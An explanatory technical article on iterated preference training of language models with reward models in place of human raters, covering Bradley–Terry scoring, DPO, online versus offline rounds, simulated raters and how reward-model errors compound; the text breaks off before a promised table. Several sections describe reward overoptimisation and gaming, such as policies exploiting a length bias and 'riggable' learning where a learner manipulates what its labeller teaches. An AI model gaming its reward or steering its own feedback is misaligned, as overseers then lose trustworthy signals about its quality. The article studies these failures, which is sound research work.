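# Preference training when a reward model replaces human raters: how errors compound and how much human feedback is needed

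## What happens when a reward model labels the training data?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers rather than by imitating text. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Because human labeling costs money, people compare only a sample of the answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions then supply most of the preferences used in training. Developers often repeat this process in rounds, in which the language model writes new answers, the reward model picks the better ones, and the language model trains on those picks.

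InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, shows how human raters and a reward model divide the work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. Those rankings trained the reward model. The last step used 31,000 prompts without human labels. The language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues note that the preferences involved were mostly those of the contractors and the researchers, and they do not claim to have captured "human values" at large.

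Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a probability distribution over answers, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes answer y given prompt x.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters pick winners and do not hand out scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

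$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers score 2.0 and 1.2, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the formula predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer about 69% of the time. Scores of 102.0 and 101.2 give the same prediction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that only differences matter, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The scores also don't allow comparisons between answers to different prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged.

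To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach one that outputs a single number. Training then minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the answer the rater chose, y_l the one the rater rejected, and 𝔼 the average over all labelled comparisons. For the pair above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater agreed with the scores and 1.17 if the rater went the other way, so surprising choices produce the larger corrections. Each correction changes parameters that also determine the scores of other answers. That is how a reward model comes to rate answers nobody has ever read, and also how it comes to misrate them.

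The formula assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues question this because annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and a standard reward model combines their judgments into a single number.

### Training the policy on the scores

Given a reward model, the obvious plan is to make the policy produce the highest scores it can. Taken literally the plan goes wrong, because the scores are reliable only for answers resembling those that raters compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it stood before preference training:

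$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here D is the collection of prompts, r the reward model's score, π the policy under training and π_ref the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. β sets the penalty per nat. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, optimise this objective in small steps. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the score, then makes the answer more or less likely based on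 the result.

Drawing eight answers from a model and keeping the best moves the distribution by at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats. Training can move it much further. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a run at Anthropic in which the ratio π/π_ref averaged more than e²⁵.

The objective has an exact solution, which shows what β does:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

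where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Suppose the reference policy writes two answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.8. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes the better-scored one 2.2 times as often. With β = 0.1, it does so about 3,000 times as often. The equation makes no distinction between a gap of 0.8 that reflects quality and one that is a mistake of the reward model.

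Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution around. If a score determines an ideal policy, then a policy implies a score, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). That term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs, known as DPO:

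$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters and s_θ the score that the policy implies, without the term that cancels. As before, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, π_ref is the frozen reference policy, and β controls how strongly the policy is kept close to π_ref. If training starts from the reference policy, both implied scores are zero and every pair has a loss of ln 2. Each step then raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

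Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. In repeated rounds, however, a reward model chooses which answer is the winner, y_w. The DPO loss is the same whether a person or a reward model made the choice. It also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair scored 5.0 and 4.9 counts the same as a pair scored 5.0 and 1.0. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats DPO and several reinforcement learning methods as settings of one objective. In that framework, DPO corresponds to assuming that the winner is infinitely better than the loser.

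### One round, step by step

Dong and colleagues published a complete recipe with code, which makes a convenient specimen. One round goes like this:

1. The current policy writes eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, 160,000 answers in total.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
3. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes y_w and the lowest-scoring becomes y_l. The six in between play no further part, and the pair drops out if its two answers are identical.
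4. DPO updates the policy on these pairs with β = 0.1, starting from the previous round's parameters. The reference policy remains the original supervised model throughout.
5. The updated policy moves on to the next 20,000 prompts.

They ran three rounds. Each round sampled new answers instead of reusing old pairs, mainly to keep the answers *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current version of the policy. Other projects use different numbers or pairing rules. Sun and colleagues, for example, pair the best answer with a random one.

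When reinforcement learning replaces DPO, steps 1 to 4 run on one small batch at a time, and the policy generates new samples thousands of times. Researchers who use PPO therefore tend to count all the optimisation between one collection of labels and the next as one round.

People contribute to this recipe only by labelling some of the reward model's training data. Dong and colleagues say that a representative group of human labellers would be ideal but that open-source projects cannot afford one, so they assembled public comparison datasets instead. By their listing, people labelled about 273,000 of the roughly 849,000 pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 labelled the rest.

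### Where the labels come from in later rounds

Dong and colleagues used a *fixed reward model*, whose parameters do not change while the policy trains. Any mistake in the reward model in the first round is therefore still there in the third.

A developer can instead *refresh the reward model with outside labels*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) gives an algorithm for this. In each round, the policy from the previous round produces two answers to each prompt, a rater outside the loop labels the pairs, a new reward model trains on those labels, and the policy trains against the new reward model. The developer can train the new reward model on the latest labels only, on all labels so far, or on a sample of them. The policy can train against the newest reward model or an average of all of them, and it can start each round from its latest version,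 the original model or a blend. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the same cycle with human raters. Ouyang and colleagues had already noted that their steps could be repeated indefinitely in this way, though most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

In *self-labelling*, the model being trained rates its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to grade them. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. It then wrote four answers per prompt and graded each one three times, out of five, against written criteria. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair, unless they tied, and the model was trained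 on these pairs with DPO. The first batch had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942. Because the same parameters write and grade, every update to the writer also changes the grader. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the log-probability the model assigns to it, and the reference policy resets to the current policy every round. That version uses no outside judgement after the start.

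Training loops also differ in whether people keep contributing labels. An *anchored loop* receives some new human labels in later rounds, while a *closed loop* receives none after the start. Loops with a fixed reward model are closed, and so is self-labelling as Yuan and colleagues practised it, even though human work went into their starting data. A loop with a refreshed reward model is anchored if people supply the fresh labels, but closed if GPT-4 supplies them, however often the reward model is retrained.

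### Answer keys and language-model judges

For mathematics and code, a program can often replace the learned reward model by checking the result against an answer key or a set of tests and returning 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues explain that nobody then has to estimate a hidden preference from noisy choices, so the errors of a fitted reward model do not arise in that form. Exploration becomes the larger problem, since a model that almost never solves a problem almost never receives a reward. An answer key also covers only what someone can check, which leaves out tone, helpfulness and much of safety.

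A prompted judge is more similar to a learned reward model. It is a language model that grades answers using written instructions, like the five-point list that Yuan and colleagues used, and it may not have been trained on comparisons for that purpose. Such training can affect accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested both versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. On the hard chat questions, the prompted version scored 44.3 and the version trained on comparisons scored 65.0. Because this was a small model from 2024, the gap is weak evidence about judges built on today's models.

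Findings about learned reward models should carry over to AI judges if they depend only on training hard against an imperfect scorer. Liu and colleagues say that bias, overconfidence or unfamiliar inputs in an AI judge can distort training in the same way. Measured relationships between error and the number of human comparisons may not carry over, because a prompted judge may have no comparison dataset to vary in size. A judge with frozen parameters also cannot learn errors from the policy's answers, whereas the grader in a self-labelling loop can.

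### Simulated raters

Checking whether higher scores still mean better answers requires human judgements at many points in a training run, and a great many at each point if the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of the human raters. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, treated its scores as the truth, and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels and then optimised against these smaller models. They could compute the "true" score with the large model as often as they liked during optimisation.

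A reward model that labels training data in place of people is a *simulated rater*; papers call it a "gold" reward model, an oracle or a ground-truth judge. The practice is now common, and the models vary widely in size. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to label 1,000 prompts a round, while Sun and colleagues used one with 340 billion parameters. The "preference labels" in these experiments record a model's scores, so an experiment can imitate an anchored loop without any human raters. Gao and colleagues themselves note that the set-up leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

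### Overoptimisation, drift and gaming

The *proxy score* is the score the reward model gives an answer, as opposed to the rating people would give it. *Overoptimisation* is continuing to train after a higher proxy score no longer means a better answer. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the simulated rater's score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

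Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers is enough to produce a mild form of the problem. If a reward model scores eight equally good answers with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring answer will have an average error of about +1.4 and the bottom one about −1.4. Bradley–Terry turns that 2.8-point gap into a 94 per cent preference, although the answers are equally good. Over thousands of prompts, random errors largely cancel out, but errors that always go in the same direction do not. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were generally better among those that raters saw, a reward model may score length itself, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between score and length of 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for an older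 one.

*Drift* is the movement of the policy, over successive rounds, towards answers that people would not prefer. KL divergence does not measure drift, because a policy can improve greatly while moving many nats from its reference, or change in one small but objectionable way while moving very few.

The length example shows one kind of gaming, in which the policy exploits a fixed error in the reward model. The policy doesn't have to intend this, because training rewards whatever scores well. When the reward model is retrained on the policy's answers, the policy can also influence what the reward model learns next. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this can happen by accident. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, and features that it underrates disappear. Once the policy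 stops writing varied answers, raters have few examples they can use to correct the mistake.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out the mathematics. They divide the full effect of a policy update into the usual term, which treats the reward model as fixed, and a "parameter-steering" term for the way the policy's answers will shift the reward model at its next retraining. Standard methods compute only the usual term. In a simplified form, the missing part for a given answer is proportional to

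$$-\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where U is the answer's true quality, φ stands for the reward model's parameters, and the squared gradient says how far training on this answer would move its own score. For an overrated answer the expression is negative. Accurate labels are about to bring that score down, so an update that looked ahead would discount the answer now. Standard training pursues it anyway, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that the resulting data can entrench the error, above all when the reward model is too small to represent what people really prefer. Their derivation does assume a reward-model loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks do not have.

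Looking ahead is the solution on this account, but an older paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), treats it as the danger. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The mother will recommend banking, which pays 10, and the father will recommend medicine, which pays 1. A child who cares only about the eventual payoff will ask the mother. They call this learning process *riggable* because the learner's own actions shift what it can expect to learn. They call a process *uninfluenceable* when what the learner learns depends only on facts outside its control.

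The disagreement arises mostly from different assumptions about the labels. Gauthier and colleagues assume a rater who judges every answer correctly, so foresight mainly means anticipating corrections, although their full formula also rewards answers that would raise the reward model's scores. In the career example, the choice of whom to ask determines the answer, and foresight rewards manipulation. Neither case closely matches a reward model that retrains on its own labels, because no accurate label will arrive to lower the score of an overrated answer.

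## What is gained by replacing human raters?

The most obvious gain is the volume of labels. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, found that a policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 training steps, which used about 256,000 labelled samples. At one comparison a minute, one person would need 533 eight-hour days to label that many. InstructGPT's 40 contractors could have finished in under three working weeks, so cost is only part of the difficulty. The policy also changes at every step, so developers would have to pause the run 2,000 times to get human opinions on its current answers.

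Collecting the labels beforehand avoids the wait, but they describe answers that the policy may no longer write, or never wrote. Dong and colleagues compared two of Google's small open models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B, on 15,000 prompts and found an average KL divergence of 456.4. By comparison, picking the best of eight answers moves a model by at most 1.2 nats. Labels on the larger model's answers would mostly concern text that the smaller one almost never produces.

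Preference training is *offline* if the dataset is fixed in advance, and *online* if the policy keeps writing new answers that a person or a model labels during training.

### Coverage

A policy learns from a preference pair only about the ways the two answers differ. Suppose the ideal policy would include a worked example in half its answers, and the current one does so in 1%. In about 2% of pairs from the current policy, one answer will have a worked example and the other won't, so the policy can learn about worked examples from only about 200 of 10,000 comparisons. Once it includes them in 10% of its answers, that number rises to about 1,800.

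Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, build a theory of repeated rounds on this effect. They describe each answer by a list of features and let training adjust only the weight on each feature. V(π) is the covariance of those features among the answers that policy π writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The coverage of the ideal policy π* by the current policy π is

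$$C_{\pi \to \pi^*} = \inf\{\,C > 0 : V(\pi^*) \preceq C\, V(\pi)\,\}$$

C is the largest factor, in any direction of feature space, by which the ideal policy's answers vary more than the current policy's. A lower C is better. If worked examples are the only feature, C is about 25 for the policy that includes them in 1% of its answers and 2.8 for the policy that includes them in 10%.

Now suppose the current weights lie within a distance r_k of the ideal ones, and DPO trains on n fresh pairs. Up to constants and a logarithm, the new distance obeys

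$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r of the ideal. A policy that has moved closer has better coverage, and its next n pairs pin the weights down more tightly. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

Collecting preference pairs in on-policy rounds can take far fewer labels than collecting them only from the starting policy. Let R be the maximum distance between the ideal weights and the starting weights, and let ε be the acceptable error. In the worst case, training only on pairs from the starting policy requires at least on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs. On-policy rounds require roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) ln(R/ε). With C(R) = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 pairs for the starting policy alone and about 3,700 for on-policy rounds. These figures omit constants, which are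 large and differ between the two formulas.

Before any of this can begin, however, the starting policy still has to supply a first batch of about C(R) pairs. If that policy practically never writes a good kind of answer, fresh sampling will not find it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the same limit for online preference methods in general. Not every fresh answer is worth labelling, either. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut online annotation costs by 42% by estimating where new samples would add something to old data.

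Kim and colleagues also tested the idea on real models. In a summarisation task where one reward model labelled all the pairs, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy that wrote new answers in each of five rounds did much better than one that made five passes over the first round's pairs. The second policy levelled off early and even got worse after the first pass. The difference was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, which they tested on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with answers from GPT-4, and the score is corrected for length. The Llama model's score rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds. Three passes of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%, about 70% of the total on-policy improvement.

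### Early comparisons of old and fresh answers

Guo and colleagues had made the practical case for replacing human raters two years earlier. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 online. At each step, the current policy wrote two answers to a prompt, a large PaLM 2 judged which was better, and DPO updated the policy on the result. The judge compared the answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. For comparison, they ran offline DPO on existing human labels. On summarisation, human raters preferred the online model's output 63.7% of the time and the offline model's 7.7%, with ties making up the rest. Offline DPO improved at first, but its performance dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps.

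A prompted labeller is also easy to redirect, because changing its instructions doesn't require a new dataset or reward model. When Guo and colleagues prompted it to prefer "helpful and very short" answers, average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the 3.19 for the model before preference training.

Their main comparison changed both the labeller and the answers, because the offline model learned from people's labels on old answers and the online model from PaLM 2's labels on new ones. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept the labeller the same. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs ranked by a small reward model, PairRM, first using answers from an existing dataset and then using Mistral's own. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8% to 23.7%. Without the length correction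 it rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the answers also grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, so much of that gain probably came from length. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, made the opposite change, replacing a model's own answers with another model's. Scores never rose by more than 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, well short of the gains from training on the model's own answers.

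It is odd that online training should help when the labeller is a reward model trained on the same comparisons that offline training would use, since the reward model adds no new information about anyone's preferences. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined the question with an 11-billion-parameter simulated rater, which relabelled four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on those labels, while the online policies trained on fresh answers labelled by a smaller preference model that had learned from the same labels. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally did better according to the simulated rater, and they reached higher peaks on all four datasets, though both groups eventually overoptimised.

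Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them, and trained offline on the result. The shuffled data covered exactly the same answers as the online data, yet it helped little on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs need only be roughly current. Training offline on pairs of answers from the finished online policy did not help much either, although those answers were much better. Offline training did improve when the answers were close to those of the starting policy.

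Coverage of the whole dataset therefore cannot be the full explanation. The theory of Kim and colleagues assumes that each round finds the exact minimum of its loss, in which case the order of the pairs within a round makes no difference. Real training takes small steps from the current policy, so the order may matter a good deal.

### The open recipe and its successors

*RLHF Workflow*, by Dong and colleagues, gives a three-round recipe that others can run for preference training with a reward model in place of human raters. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 10.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval before preference training, 22.5% after offline DPO and 37.2% after three rounds with the reward model as labeller. Meta's own chat version of the same model scored 22.9%. Results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed about the same or improved slightly.

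There is reason to be cautious about the size of that jump. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but performance on the academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They chose the published model after people had checked its answers to a random set of prompts. When they subtracted a length penalty from the reward, the AlpacaEval score rose to 41.9% and average answers on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, shrank from 656 tokens to 382, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. The two benchmarks, both scored by automatic judges, therefore rank the published model and the length-penalty model in opposite order.

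Researchers still use this kind of loop, and the 2026 chat experiment by Kim and colleagues took its reward model from the same open-source project. Some prominent later models were trained with reinforcement learning that samples and scores answers continuously, without stopping to build a dataset of the best and worst. Sun and colleagues name two such algorithms: RLOO, used to train Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used to train DeepSeek-R1. Both sample several answers to a prompt and judge each one against the others, which removes the need for the extra value-estimating network that PPO requires. Both also use the scores themselves, which may be an advantage, because *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI labeller's scores agreed with human judgement more often than its pairwise choices did.

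*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses GRPO in all its experiments. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research and also graded them as a prompted reward model, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. Training directly on Opus 4.5's scores gave an upper limit on performance, but the paper describes this approach as impractical for ordinary training.

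### Three rounds with a strong judge

Sun and colleagues asked which of these design choices matter when the labels are correct by definition. They used a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the simulated rater. The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 already trained to imitate 100,000 answers from a related Nemotron model. After preference training, they compared its answers with those of the starting model on user prompts similar to the training prompts and on the AlpacaEval prompts. The win rates below are percentages, with the starting model set at 50.

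| Round | User prompts, offline | User prompts, online | AlpacaEval prompts, offline | AlpacaEval prompts, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 85.5 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 88.0 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 93.8 |

"Offline" here means that the policy generated a new set of answers at the start of each round and then trained on that fixed set. Online training was clearly better in the first round, but the two were nearly equal by the third. Each 70B figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or two means little. Generating new answers between rounds seems to provide most of the benefit of online training with much less computation.

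The rounds changed more than the answers, though. Later rounds added new prompts, and each round made the previous round's policy the new reference policy. Kim and colleagues work out what that second change does under ideal optimisation:

$$\pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Three rounds at penalty β therefore have the same target policy as one round at β/3. Sun and colleagues argue that the two differ in practice because developers can check the quality of each new reference policy. Kim and colleagues still saw a decline with REBEL, a method that resets the reference this way. Its AlpacaEval score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

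Nemotron labelled the training pairs, and its scores also determined which checkpoint to keep and decided each comparison behind the win rates in the table. The 93.8% therefore measures how thoroughly the policy learned Nemotron's preferences. If Nemotron scores confident phrasing too highly, for example, training will add confident phrasing and the win rate will rise. Nemotron's errors cannot lower a win rate computed this way, so the 93.8% cannot reveal overoptimisation against Nemotron.

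Sun and colleagues chose this arrangement because it isolates how well each algorithm optimizes for a given target. That makes it sensible for comparing algorithms, but the results are poor evidence of what people would prefer. In a preliminary experiment, they also tried an outside check, the MT-Bench benchmark with Mistral Large 2 as judge, but the scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

Developers who rely on human raters have a finite set of labels and cannot consult the raters about every new answer. To simulate this, Sun and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the Nemotron-labelled pairs and used it to guide online training. The 70B policy won only 52.2% or 53.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its starting point, depending on the algorithm, while plain offline DPO on the same pairs had reached 82.2%. As online training went on, the learned reward model's scores kept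 rising while Nemotron's fell. Even the 52–54% win rates slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used Nemotron's scores to pick the best checkpoint, which a developer without access to the true judge could not do.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tang and colleagues, whose online policies beat offline ones using a learned preference model. The source of the offline pairs may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues sampled theirs from the starting policy, which Tang and colleagues found to help offline training, whereas Tang and colleagues' original datasets contained answers from other sources. The studies also differed in model size and in the design of the learned labeller, and neither isolates the cause.

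### How much depends on the labeller

Guo and colleagues compared online DPO, which trains on fresh answers labelled by a model, with offline DPO, which trains on old answers labelled by people. They varied the size of the labeller. On summarisation, with Google's Gemini Pro as judge, online DPO won 82.1% of comparisons when the labeller was the large PaLM 2, 46.7% when it was medium-sized, and 35.8% when it was the same size as the policy. With the smallest labeller, human raters also found online DPO no better than offline DPO, though they saw less of a difference, scoring them 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

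A larger reward model is not always better, however. When Dong and colleagues replaced their 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM and changed nothing else, the AlpacaEval result fell from 37.2% to 20.7%, below that of offline DPO. Training loss was lower with UltraRM, so the loss curve did not show the decline. Dong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM's labels may have been more consistent and easier to learn than those of their own reward model.

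A strong labeller can also make the training method look better than it is. The model that writes the initial demonstrations is commonly weaker than the one that judges the answers, so a better model is introduced halfway through training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all the improvement from reinforcement learning on AI feedback to this difference between the models.

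Sun and colleagues make the same division in their recommendations. They recommend repeated online training against a strong reward model or an answer key where one exists, and offline training with a newly labelled dataset in each round where the developer can pay for enough human labelling.

The proofs of Kim and colleagues contain the same condition. Their convergence result for DPO assumes a labeller that follows the true preferences exactly. With any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. For training on a reward model's scores, they prove that the final error is at most the largest of three terms. One shrinks as the policy writes more answers per round, and another as the number of rounds grows. The third is the reward model's error on the answers that the ideal policy would write, and neither more answers nor more rounds will reduce it.

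## How does a reward model's error grow from round to round?

A fixed reward model makes the same error on a given answer in every round. Its average error on the policy's answers grows when, from round to round, the policy produces a larger share of answers that the reward model overrates. This can happen even if the reward model was accurate and unbiased on the answers that raters compared.

### Selection

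Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true value plus an error, where value and error are independent and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average error of a randomly drawn answer is zero. If we instead draw eight answers and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 2.01, because scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the largest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that average. The chosen answer is therefore better than a typical answer by about 1.01 on average, and the reward model overrates it by the same amount.

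For other variances, Gao and colleagues give the expected true value v of an answer with score r, measuring both from their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid r] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}\; r$$

where e is the error. They class this as one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Harder selection widens the gap between score and value, but value still goes up. The best of 1,000 answers scores about 4.58 in this example, and 2.29 of that is real. Selection alone can therefore explain why a policy falls short of its scores, but not why its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues saw their simulated rater's scores fall, and concluded that either the errors had a different distribution or another effect was at work.

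### Distribution shift

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those in its training data. The policy's answers then become less like that data, and Wolf and colleagues point out that the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it was trained on.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, include a limit on the damage in their analysis of choosing answers by an imperfect score. If ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, its average absolute error on the answers of a new policy π is at most

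$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

For the best of N answers, the square root is N/√(2N−1), which is 2.1 when N is 8 and 22 when N is 1,000. The error reaches this ceiling only if the reward model's mistakes fall on exactly the answers that the new policy favours. This would be unlikely for a policy chosen at random, but training against the reward model steers the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

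For the KL-penalised optimum there is an exact condition. Write the optimum as π_s ∝ π_ref e^{sr}, where s = 1/β, so that a weaker penalty means a larger s. Differentiating the average true value with respect to s gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(v, r)$$

Further optimisation helps as long as score and value have a positive covariance among the answers that the policy currently writes. In the selection example, this covariance equals the variance of v, which is always positive, so value never falls. But if the reward model relies on a feature that has stopped helping, the covariance can turn negative, and from then on higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. This can happen even if score and value correlated well on the answers that the raters originally judged.

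### Resetting the reference policy

Developers add the KL penalty to stop the policy before it gets that far. Over several rounds, whether the penalty works depends on the reference policy. Kim and colleagues showed that if the reward model is fixed and each policy becomes the next round's reference, T rounds with penalty β have the same target policy as one round with penalty β/T. This is because every round reweights the previous policy by the same factor, e^{r/β}. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.02.

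If the reference stays at the starting policy, every round has the same target, and extra rounds only bring the policy closer to it. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats fixing the reference and updating it as different goals. A fixed reference keeps the policy near the starting model. An updated reference limits the size of each step but not the total distance, so over many rounds the policy maximizes the reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dong and colleagues kept the original reference in their three-round recipe, while Sun and colleagues updated it every round.

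*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that penalises distance from both the previous policy and the original reference. With suitable step sizes, the policy settles at a penalised optimum instead of continuing to move every round.

### A worked example

Describe each answer by its quality q and its length l. Among the starting policy's answers, q has mean 0 and variance 0.25, l has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two are independent and normal. The true value of an answer is

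$$v = q + l - 0.25\,l^2$$

so extra length helps up to l = 2, two standard deviations above the starting average, and hurts after that. Only about 2% of the starting answers are longer than this. The reward model's score is r = q + l. It misses the squared term, but apart from a constant it is the best linear fit to the true value on the starting answers, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. A check before training would find little wrong with it.

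If β = 1 and each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, each round multiplies the reference distribution by e^r and normalizes the result. For a normal distribution, this keeps the variance the same and raises each feature's mean by its variance times its weight in r. Each round therefore raises mean quality by 0.25 and mean length by 1. After T rounds, the mean score is 1.25T. The average of l² is T² + 1, so the mean true value is 1.25T − 0.25T² − 0.25.

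The table gives the results, including the correlation between score and true value among each round's answers. The last two columns show what happens if raters label new answers every round and the developer refits the reward model.

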